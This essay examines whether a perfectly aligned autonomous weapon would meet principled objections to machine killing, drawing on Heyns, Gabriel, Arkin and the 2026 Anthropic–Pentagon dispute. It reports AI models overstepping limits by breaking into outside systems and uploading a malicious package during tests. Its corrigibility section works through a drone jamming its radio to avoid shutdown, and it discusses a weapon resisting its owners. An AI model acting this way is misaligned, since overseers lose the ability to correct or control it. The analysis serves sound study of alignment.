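# Would a perfectly aligned military AI answer the humanitarian objection to machine killing?

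## Two kinds of objection to weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This follows a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, and campaigners against such weapons use much the same one, according to Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*. People still build, deploy and activate the weapon, but they do not decide which particular target it will hit or when. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot chooses the target and fires. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, most recently in November 2026.

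At least one such weapon, the Israeli Harpy, arguably exists already. This cruise missile circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then dives on the source without anyone confirming the target first. Horowitz says "arguably" because the answer depends on what it means to "select" a target. If the term covers any munition that homes in on something after launch, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. Other weapons come close to qualifying. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, uses its own radar to find an aircraft, but a pilot picked that aircraft out before firing, so most people do not count it as autonomous. Many warships carry guns with an automatic mode that the crew can switch on when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to handle, though the crew can still override it.

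Horowitz worries that the Harpy will destroy its target radar whether the radar stands on a military base or on the roof of a school. The Harpy is a simple machine, and he does not think it unpredictable, but if the radar is on a school, the missile may kill children while working exactly as its makers intended. Whether the attack was lawful then depends on what the people who launched it knew and had checked.

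Two rules of war apply to this case. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are. Proportionality covers civilian harm that the attacker expects but does not aim to cause. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The radar is a lawful target, so somebody has to weigh the military advantage of destroying it against the expected harm to the children.

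The treaty gives no formula for the weighing. As Christof Heyns points out in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, military lawyers rely on good faith, common sense and what a reasonable commander would do, and the value of a target changes over the course of the fighting. Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons in 2013 as the UN's expert on unlawful killings. His way of dividing up the debate is still the most useful.

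### Can they do it, and should they?

Some people object to these weapons because they fear the machine will go wrong. It might mistake a hunter with a rifle for a fighter, meet a situation its programmers never imagined, or carry out its task in a way nobody wanted. AI researchers discuss much of this as a problem of alignment. An AI system is aligned when its aims and behaviour match a chosen standard, such as its user's intentions, the law or sound morality. Fear of losing control is the same kind of objection. Horowitz mentions the possibility that the weapons of several countries might interact as trading algorithms did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, with nobody intending the result. A machine that did none of these things would satisfy people who object for these reasons.

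Others object to letting a machine decide to kill a person, even if it picks the right person and does exactly what its commander asked. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning groups, both take this view, as do some governments and many philosophers. Because their objection isn't about accuracy, evidence of better aim does little to change their minds.

Many people hold both views at once. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), fourteen scholars who filed a brief in an American court case that March, argued that present technology makes autonomous targeting "highly imprudent", and said it compares poorly with the safety standard Waymo sets for its driverless cars. They also said they would reject the weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". As they read it, Catholic teaching on just war requires a particular human judgment about proportionality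 and about who is a noncombatant, and a machine's output cannot replace that judgment, however accurate it is.

The type of organisation also does not predict the type of objection. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous weapons "affronts to our dignity and liberty" in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). The institute has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so one might have expected an argument about malfunction.

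Heyns separates the two concerns with a pair of questions. One, "Can they do it?", is about whether machine targeting would comply with the rules of war at least as well as human targeting does. He does not require perfection, since human soldiers often break these rules. He imagines a sort of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine carried out. He thought machines could follow the rule of distinction in a limited range of cases and the rule of proportionality in even fewer, and that both ranges would grow as the technology improved.

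The question "Should they do it?" is whether a machine ought to have the power of life and death over people even after it has passed that test. Questions about accuracy mostly concern people the law protects, such as civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. The "should" question also covers enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill. Such a soldier is a lawful target, so if the weapon's use still wrongs him, the wrong must lie in how he is killed. Heyns thinks it does wrong him, chiefly because such a death undermines human dignity. He would keep the prohibition even if autonomous weapons saved many lives.

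A contingent objection, which Heyns calls "pragmatic", rests on the limits of present technology and no longer applies if engineers overcome them. A non-contingent objection, or objection of principle, would hold however well the machine performed.

We can tell the two kinds of objection apart by supposing that the machine succeeds and asking whether the objector would still have a reason to object. The distinction is easy to misuse because it does not depend on how confident the objector is or how soon the technology might arrive. Someone may be certain that no computer will ever weigh military advantage against civilian lives as well as a good commander can. That objection is very pessimistic but still contingent, and Heyns himself counts people who hold it among the pragmatists.

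The distinction is also better for classifying arguments than people, since one person can make both kinds. Heyns clearly defends the objection of principle, but some of his arguments for it are contingent. For example, he argues that killing by autonomous weapons is arbitrary, partly because such weapons are "to some extent unpredictable" amid the complexity of war. A more predictable weapon would weaken that argument. He also argues that whoever programs or activates the weapon decides on a death in advance and in the abstract, without knowing the circumstances in which the weapon will eventually fire. This second argument applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

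### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute put both kinds of objection in the news, often together. The American company Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model. Such models are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce language and, when given tools, to carry out tasks. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to drop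 them. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it supply the model without restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive replied publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but refused to power them because "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". He added that "without proper oversight" these weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" of professional soldiers, and that they "need to be deployed with proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

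The word "today" shows that the remark about reliability is contingent. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, and people who think a kind of weapon is wrong in itself do not usually offer to improve it. The remark about national defence also suggests that the objection is contingent. Nothing in the statement suggests the strained position that a weapon is wrong in principle but that a country may need it anyway, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons".

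The remark about judgment is also a contingent objection, though it is harder to classify. A reader who already objects in principle might take it to mean that a soldier's judgment has a worth of its own, which no machine could supply. But Amodei wrote about whether one can *rely* on the weapon to exercise judgment, and that is a matter of performance. If a machine's judgment were as good as a soldier's, his sentence would give no ground for refusing it. Meeting that standard would require much more of the machine than hitting what it aims at.

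The objection about oversight is hard to classify as either kind. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei first described the "basic unpredictability" of AI models, a technical problem that nobody has solved. He then raised what he called an "oversight question" about a large army of drones or robots with no human soldiers making the decisions. Better engineering would not answer this second worry and might make it worse, because an army of flawless drones would do whatever the person commanding it wants. Amodei seems to think that guardrails could answer it once somebody builds them, which makes it a worry about institutions and not a claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

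On 27 February, quinn (2026), a commenter on a forum copy of the statement, found it "weird" that one of the two red lines was a moral one drawn from political philosophy, while the other was "not wrong but early". The moral line was the one on domestic surveillance, which Amodei had called "incompatible with democratic values" without suggesting that a better model would change this. The commenter expected Anthropic to gladly power autonomous weapons once the models were good enough, and suspected that some of its employees and supporters had missed this. The comment reads the statement correctly on reliability, but does not mention the sentences about oversight and guardrails, which set a second condition that a good model alone would not meet.

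Human Rights Watch responded on 3 March, describing Anthropic's conditions as "ethical red lines" and urging governments, then meeting in Geneva, to strengthen a draft treaty. The reasons it gives in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) are almost all contingent on how the weapons perform. It says autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and cannot read subtle signs of what people intend. Biases in their algorithms could bring disproportionate harm to people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Even the accountability objection is contingent, since operators and developers would be difficult to hold to account *because* the systems are opaque and unpredictable.

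A campaigner with two arguments can honestly use the one that more of the audience already accepts, and in March 2026 the unreliability of AI was hard to deny. But the choice carries a risk. Anthropic and Human Rights Watch looked like allies because they opposed the same weapon at the same time and mostly gave the same sort of reason. If AI becomes reliable enough that this reason no longer holds, Anthropic has left itself free to change its mind, while Human Rights Watch would have to fall back on an argument it did not make on this occasion. The Catholic ethicists who supported Anthropic in court saw this difference from the start. They described their own position as "more strident" because Anthropic's rested on the current limitations of the technology.

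Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But it would not accept a supplier having a say in the matter. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

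He carried out the first of his threats under two different laws, and the courts have so far split. On 27 August the federal court in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company had requested a rehearing. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged it likely to succeed.

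Despite the insults, the Pentagon and Anthropic both feared a machine that fails to do what its users require. Anthropic worried about a model that kills the wrong person, and the Pentagon worried about a model that stops when a commander needs it. A sufficiently dependable machine would reassure them both. It would not reassure the Catholic ethicists, who had put the objection of principle before the Washington court, and it would not have reassured Heyns. He predicted that one question would "haunt the debate in the future": what to say if autonomous weapons become clearly better at targeting than people are. To judge the objection of principle, one has to assume that the engineers succeed completely and then ask what remains of the objection.

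## What "perfectly aligned" could mean for a weapon

Calling a weapon perfectly aligned means very little until we know what it is aligned with, because alignment is a relation between a system and a standard. The 2025 survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* found that researchers used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment. The difference between these targets can determine whether a weapon kills a prisoner, even if it may not matter much for a shopping assistant.

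*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part, building a standard into a machine so that it reliably acts on it, and a normative part, choosing the standard. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that the two can be fully separated. Much of modern AI learns by maximising a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, but fits badly with the idea that some things may not be done to a person whatever the benefit. The rule of distinction is a prohibition of this kind, since no military advantage makes it lawful to aim at a civilian. Assuming perfect alignment sets this difficulty aside, because it supposes that engineers have managed to build in the chosen standard, but it leaves open which standard to choose.

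### Aligned with what?

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a particular person, its operator, if it is trying to do what that operator wants. He called this "intent alignment" in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to buy what that person wanted. By the same reasoning, a weapon that mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier and destroys it might be perfectly aligned.

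That is too weak to test the humanitarian objection, because someone who worries about dead civilians does not care whether the weapon tried to follow its standard. Perfect alignment therefore has to include competence, meaning that the weapon understands its standard and always follows it. It need not include omniscience. Suppose a family is hiding in a cellar where no sensor or informant could have found them. A weapon that destroys the house may kill them without breaking the law, which judges attackers on what they could reasonably have known.

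Christiano admits that "what the operator wants" is itself unclear. Gabriel distinguishes six possible standards. A machine aligned with *instructions* does literally what its user tells it. For example, a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. A weapon told to destroy every vehicle on a certain road after midnight would destroy an ambulance. A machine aligned with *intentions* would spare the ambulance, because the commander did not mean to include it. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions, but he points out that people can intend foolish or cruel things.

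A machine could instead infer its user's *revealed preferences* from what the user does. A weapon that learned from a unit's past strikes would pick up the unit's bad habits along with its good ones, and it would have little to go on in a rare emergency. *Informed preferences* are what the user would want if they were rational and knew the facts. They help with mistakes but not with malice, since a vengeful officer who knew all the facts would still want revenge. A weapon could also be aligned with the user's *interests*, but an act that is good for the user, such as stealing, may still be wrong.

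That leaves *values*, where the machine does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel prefers principles of this kind because they can combine obedience to a user with limits on what the user may ask for. But somebody has to choose the principles, and people disagree about morality. He concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory.

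Gabriel's list does not include law separately, though law is the obvious candidate for a weapon. The law of war comes fairly close to what he is looking for. Governments with very different moral outlooks negotiated it, and 196 states have joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, according to Arkin, Wagner and colleagues in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Three weapons and three orders

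Three standards of perfect alignment matter most for the argument about killing by machine. An intent-aligned weapon follows its commander's intentions, a law-aligned weapon follows the law of war, and a morally aligned weapon follows the correct moral view. Nobody knows the correct moral view in full, and Gabriel would advise engineers not to wait for it. The morally aligned weapon is still useful as a limiting case, because no machine could behave better.

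Armed forces would like all of this at once. The research by Arkin and colleagues, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funds, groups legal compliance, ethics and the commander's intent together as "military operational values". The British government's definition of an autonomous system includes the ability to understand "higher-level intent and direction", as Enemark told a parliamentary committee in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*. But intent, law and morality sometimes require different things.

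The law of war consists mostly of prohibitions. It allows an army to attack an enemy tank but does not require it to, so a weapon guided only by the law would have no reason to attack anything. We therefore define a law-aligned weapon as one that carries out every order the law permits and no others.

Now suppose that a commander fighting a just war gives each weapon three orders.

- Destroy an enemy tank with its crew inside. There are no civilians nearby.
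- Fire on enemy fighters who have put down their rifles and raised a white flag. The commander has seen the flag and wants them dead anyway. The law protects fighters who have surrendered.
- Kill a boy of fourteen who is shooting at a patrol from a hillside. The patrol could drive out of range without risk.

Arkin and colleagues call cases like the boy's a "soldier's dilemma". Killing a child who is openly attacking may be legal as self-defence, but they want the soldier to consider whether there is another way. In the boy's case there is, and a decent commander would take it.

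| Order | Intent-aligned weapon | Law-aligned weapon | Morally aligned weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the tank and its crew | Fires | Fires | Fires, unless killing by machine is wrong in itself |
| Fire on the surrendering fighters | Fires | Refuses | Refuses |
| Kill the boy | Fires | Fires | Refuses |

If Heyns was right that no machine should have the power to kill people, a morally aligned weapon would never knowingly fire on anybody, including the tank crew. So nobody can answer Heyns by promising to build a morally aligned weapon, because he and his opponents disagree about whether such a weapon would ever kill.

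The intent-aligned weapon has not malfunctioned when it shoots the surrendering fighters. If the commander had given the order before the flag went up and would now want to cancel it, the weapon would have spared them, whereas a weapon that followed instructions literally would still have fired. Intent alignment therefore protects prisoners from a careless order, but not from a commander who wants them killed.

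In the table, the correct moral view covers what a good person would do, not only what duty demands. This matters because sparing the boy could be seen as an act of mercy, which is more than morality requires, and a weapon could then do its whole duty and still shoot him. Readers who think the patrol should shoot can substitute a case of their own, because the argument needs only one lawful attack that it would be better not to carry out. Enemark, a professor of international relations, notes that people have sometimes declined to kill an enemy soldier when the rules allowed it. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think a machine is incapable of this kind of goodness. The table records only whether the weapon fires, not whether a weapon that holds its fire is showing mercy.

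A morally aligned weapon might show more mercy than a law-aligned one, but it might also occasionally do something the law forbids. Enemark points out that a rule can be unethical, in general or in particular circumstances, and that breaking it may then be the right thing to do. A weapon that acted on this reasoning could alarm a government that had promised to obey the law.

An intent-aligned weapon does what its commander orders, while a morally aligned weapon does what is right. The two will respond alike to every order only if every order is right. Better engineering cannot ensure this, because it depends entirely on the person giving the orders. It would make the weapon carry out the order against the surrendering fighters more reliably, and a ruler could misuse a whole army of such weapons. A law-aligned weapon has a milder version of the same problem, because it matches the morally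 aligned one only if every lawful order is right and every unlawful order is wrong.

### Whose intentions count

The person the weapon kills is not among the people whose intentions it serves. This is easy to miss because researchers developed the idea of alignment mostly with helpful assistants in mind. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on a single human operator, and Gabriel's discussion of his six standards concentrates on one person with one machine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences and well-being or other people's as well. Leaving other people out is a minor flaw in an assistant that books flights, but it is much more serious in a weapon, which exists to harm people against their will.

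An intent-aligned weapon takes the tank crew's wish to go home into account only if its commander cares about it, and the weapon would still be perfectly aligned if the commander did not. A law-aligned weapon offers the crew a little more protection, since it has to spare them once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Their own government has also very probably agreed to those rules, but not to the enemy commander's intentions. A morally aligned weapon gives their lives whatever moral weight they have. Gabriel's wording, on which an individual or a society defines the values, is hard to apply in war, because there are at least two societies and they are trying to defeat each other.

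### Corrigibility

Naming a standard doesn't settle what happens when people want to change or stop the machine. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They set out at least four conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they have broken. It must preserve people's ability to correct it, even if it modifies itself or builds other systems.

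An agent that maximises a score will not usually meet these conditions, because it can score more by staying switched on. One remedy is to award points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but it is hard to pick the right number of points. Imagine a drone that gets 10 points for finishing its mission, and an operator who has a 50% chance of pressing the button. The drone can jam its own radio, which lowers the chance of a shutdown to 10% but takes 1 point off the mission score. If the drone gets 2 points for shutting down, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 if it leaves the radio alone and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 if it jams it, so it jams the radio.

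Raising the award to 20 points gives the drone an incentive to get itself shut down. It can now expect 15 points if it behaves normally. If it gives up 1 mission point to do something alarming, and this raises the chance of a shutdown to nine in ten, it can expect 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 points. An award of exactly 10 removes the incentive either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one, since the drone can then expect 9.1 points for jamming the radio, 9.9 for alarming the operator and 10 for doing neither. But it also has no incentive to repair a broken shutdown button, because its expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses it. Soares and colleagues examined several schemes, could not show that any of them met all their requirements, and left the problem "wide-open".

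A perfectly intent-aligned weapon avoids this problem by definition, because it stops whenever the commander wants it to. The morally aligned weapon is a harder case. Suppose the people in charge of it want to remove its moral constraints before they send it into a village. A corrigible weapon would let them, while a morally aligned weapon would have a good reason to resist, so a weapon cannot always be both. A law-aligned weapon that was fully corrigible would follow the law only until somebody with access changed its standard. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) treats alignment and human control as separate issues, with control as only one way of securing alignment. In the village example the two conflict, since the weapon could stay aligned with morality only by escaping its owners' control.

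Corrigibility is also different from obedience. A soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners can still hand over his rifle when an officer demands it. A weapon could likewise refuse certain orders to fire and still accept every order to stop.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who thinks robots might one day behave better in war than soldiers do, has designed a weapon of roughly this kind. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it can block the attack.

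In one of their simulations, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone's control software proposes an attack. The governor receives this proposal along with sensor data, outside intelligence and two sets of rules. One set encodes the law of war and changes little between missions. The other encodes the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its forces may or must fire on a particular mission. The software converts its information about the scene into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a medical facility. Its confidence in the target's identity must also meet a threshold fixed before the mission.

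The governor then checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the drone does not fire. If it breaks none, the drone still fires only if at least one rule requires the attack. This requirement addresses the gap in the law-aligned weapon, because the rules of engagement set out which targets the drone must attack, and the law covers only which ones it may. In the simulation, the attack broke no prohibition, and the mission's rules required attacks on enemy convoys.

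The software checks proportionality last. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, here a 500-pound bomb, and tries different release points. It rejects any point from which the bomb would damage the hospital. For each remaining point it estimates the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with expected casualties, and it keeps the point with the lowest estimate. It then checks whether that much harm is acceptable, using a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. The table allows no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and a great deal at the highest. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, the drone does not fire. In the simulation, the software found a release point that spared both buildings, though anyone in the taxi might die.

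Arkin and his colleagues made up the values in the table for the demonstration. For a real weapon, somebody would have to choose them, and the treaty gives no formula for doing so. Enemark asks how anyone could measure a human life against a military objective, and he concludes that judging proportionality takes a human being. Even if he is wrong about that, a governor that follows its table flawlessly is only as lawful as the values in it, which reflect a human judgment made at a desk months before the taxi parked.

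A simulation of a 2006 case shows another limit of the governor. In the real case, the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because the men were in a cemetery, which the law protects as cultural property, not because they were mourning. That prohibition would not have applied to a funeral in an open field, and the drone had authority to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers. Given the order to kill the boy on the hillside, the governor would let the weapon fire if the mission's rules required it, unless someone had written a rule about children. The governor is designed to align a weapon with the law rather than with morality. Arkin's more recent scoring system also separates legal compliance from ethics. It gives a weapon a number for legal compliance, with 0 for illegal, and adds optional letters for ethical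 conduct beyond the law, such as a B for honour.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) asks whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answers with "an unequivocal yes". A single operator can overrule the governor to call off an attack immediately, but making the robot fire when the governor has forbidden it takes separate authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The screen shows every rule the attack would break, the operator has to acknowledge each one, and the system automatically reports the override to higher authorities.

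Arkin and colleagues allow an override because of an argument by Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, that a leader facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. They add that it may be wiser to leave the override out, so that the robot can err only by not firing. The choice matters because an override turns a law-aligned weapon into an intent-aligned one. They make much the same point when they describe an overridden robot as an extension of the soldier. With the override, two officers could agree to have the robot kill the surrendering fighters.

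### How far real systems fall short

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulation and assumed the weapon could identify its targets accurately. Real AI systems are a long way from perfect alignment with any standard. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, the models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

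Anthropic found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything. In Gabriel's terms, the models followed their instructions but lost sight of the intentions behind them. When Anthropic later recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, two newer models still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had already written in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models "are not perfectly aligned".

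*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that robots that keep learning after deployment cannot be fully aligned with human values, even in theory. It gives four reasons. It is unclear who has the authority to choose the values. A short list of values is too vague, while a long one may contradict itself. Values change over time. Engineers may be unable to teach a machine the full complexity of what people value.

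If this is right, it counts most against the morally aligned weapon. Three of the four reasons are about choosing a moral standard and keeping it up to date. The intent-aligned weapon avoids them because its standard is whatever the commander wants, and the law-aligned weapon avoids them in part because states have already agreed on a text. Only the technical obstacle applies to all three weapons. The intent-aligned weapon therefore looks like the easiest to approach in practice, even though it would shoot prisoners if its commander wanted it to.

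A perfect weapon is worth thinking about even if nobody can build one, because an objection that holds against a weapon that never errs also holds against worse weapons. But an objection that fails against a perfect weapon may still justify banning every weapon anyone knows how to make. Van Lier and colleagues want engineers to stop pursuing full alignment and ask how much misalignment a society could accept. Someone who objects to machine killing in principle would reject even a weapon with no misalignment.

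## Mistakes and responsibility: the objections a perfect machine would weaken

Most public arguments against autonomous weapons are about failure. Critics say the weapons would kill the wrong people, could not weigh civilian lives against military gains, and would leave nobody answerable for the dead. A perfect machine would more or less answer the first objection, but the other two are only partly about failure.

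### Telling civilians from fighters

The rule of distinction is hard to follow in a war where many fighters wear no uniform. A camera may pick out a rifle, but in some places men carry rifles without taking part in the fighting, and from the air a metal tube or a folded umbrella can look like one. The law protects a soldier too badly wounded to fight, even if he has had no chance to surrender, but not a soldier lying in ambush. Both lie still beside a gun, and to tell them apart one has to work out what each is doing there.

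The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Robots at war*, objected to giving such decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". That objection depends on how capable the machines are, so it has weakened as AI systems have become much more capable. It is also weaker where there are few civilians. A weapon that hunts submarines under the sea or tanks in an empty desert has a much easier task than one searching a town for insurgents.

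Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks machines could behave more ethically than human soldiers, and his *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. The most important is that a robot does not need to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, soldiers have a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber or a frightened civilian, and if they wrongly assume he is harmless, they may die. A robot can wait, because its owners lose only a machine. It also feels no fear or anger. Its sensors may become better than human eyes, it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person, and it can watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes. Finally, it need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to a story they already believe. This may have contributed to the shooting down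 of an Iranian airliner by an American warship, the USS Vincennes, in 1988.

Arkin relies on a 2006 US Army mental health survey in Iraq for evidence of how soldiers behave. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking somebody or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought they should treat all of them as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade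 who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated people.

The link with anger is the best support for Arkin, since a robot does not get angry. Many of the other figures record what troops thought rather than what they did. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, a military official said at the time that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited their leaders and training. Her claim may well be true of the troops who would allow torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who admitted to mistreating people.

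More seriously, none of the findings Arkin lists gives the rate at which soldiers shoot civilians they mistake for fighters, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. The survey also comes from a counterinsurgency, and Arkin writes in a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, that his robots are not a short-term answer to that kind of war. He has in mind narrow situations within wars between states. So exhausted soldiers on patrol in Iraq are not the ones his robots would replace first.

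Arkin does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical, and he has supported a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards. His argument depends only on the claim that a machine could behave better than soldiers do, so anyone who assumes a perfect weapon grants him more than he needs.

### Alignment and competence

Arkin's list mixes two sorts of improvement. Freedom from anger affects what a weapon tries to do, while better radar affects what it knows.

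Imagine two drones, each of which bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered. The first has good aims but lacks competence, and it attacks because its cameras are too poor to make out the white flag. The second is competent but has bad aims. It recognizes the surrender and attacks anyway, because taking prisoners would slow the advance. An investigator with only the wreckage to go on could not tell which drone had done it, but better cameras would fix the first drone and make the second deadlier. To tell the two faults apart, one has to ask what the drone would have done had it known all the facts.

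A perfect weapon has neither fault, but it will still sometimes kill civilians, such as the family hidden in the cellar. The objection about mistakes doesn't apply to that case, because no attacker could have done better, and anyone who wanted to ban the weapon because of the family's deaths would have to ban artillery too. The weapon may also kill people it has identified as civilians, when it assesses their deaths as proportionate, and that isn't a mistake either, at least not about who they are.

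The danger from the person in command remains. Arkin lists a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. Some of the reasons are states of mind that a machine would lack, such as the wish for revenge. But others, such as punishing a population, removing people who might fight later, and killing because it serves the strategy, can be deliberate policy as well as emotion. An intent-aligned weapon would not have these motives itself, but it would faithfully carry out the intentions of a commander who had them.

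### Proportionality as a judgment

No camera can detect whether a number of deaths is excessive. But ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control who wants a ban, acknowledges that commanders also have hardly any objective basis for deciding this. They have some examples and court precedents, which a programmer could put in a database. In theory, commanders are careful because they expect other people to review their decisions afterwards. The essay suggests that the same arrangement could govern machines. If people found a machine's decisions reasonable at least as consistently as they find human ones, the rule against excessive deaths might require nothing more.

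This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks machines cannot judge proportionality because it is difficult. If every case has a correct answer, a perfect weapon would find it, and the objection would weaken just as the objection about mistakes does. Some cases do seem to have one. Killing forty people to destroy a lorry full of boots would be excessive, and breaking a window to destroy a missile launcher would not.

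Suppose that destroying an enemy radar will probably kill five civilians. One experienced commander, thinking of the pilots whom the radar threatens, would accept as many as eight deaths. Another would accept no more than three. If the legal test is only what a reasonable commander would do, both may be acting lawfully. A law-aligned weapon with a general order to destroy radars would attack, because it carries out every order the law permits. Unless somebody gave it a stricter limit, it would accept as many deaths as the most permissive reasonable commander, and civilians would lose the protection they now get from more cautious ones. Greater accuracy would not change this, because the weapon would not have made an error.

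Precedent cannot settle the matter permanently either. According to ICRAC's essay, people largely accepted high-altitude saturation bombing in the Second World War, but it was far more controversial in Vietnam. A machine that perfectly matched the precedents of 1945 would have continued to permit such raids. Its owners could update it, but only after people had argued about the bombing and changed their minds, so people would still have to keep making the judgments that the machine copies.

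A stronger view is that the rule requires a person to judge, and that a correct answer from any other source does not count. Enemark and the Catholic ethicists take this view of proportionality. Many people would similarly deny that a computer had given a defendant a trial, even if it always reached the verdict a jury would have reached. The treaty's wording gives this view some support, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafters presumably had people in mind. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does plan an attack. ICRAC's essay suggests that a commander who knows the weapon's limits could make the judgment and accept responsibility for it, much as commanders do when they send out troops who may misjudge a situation.

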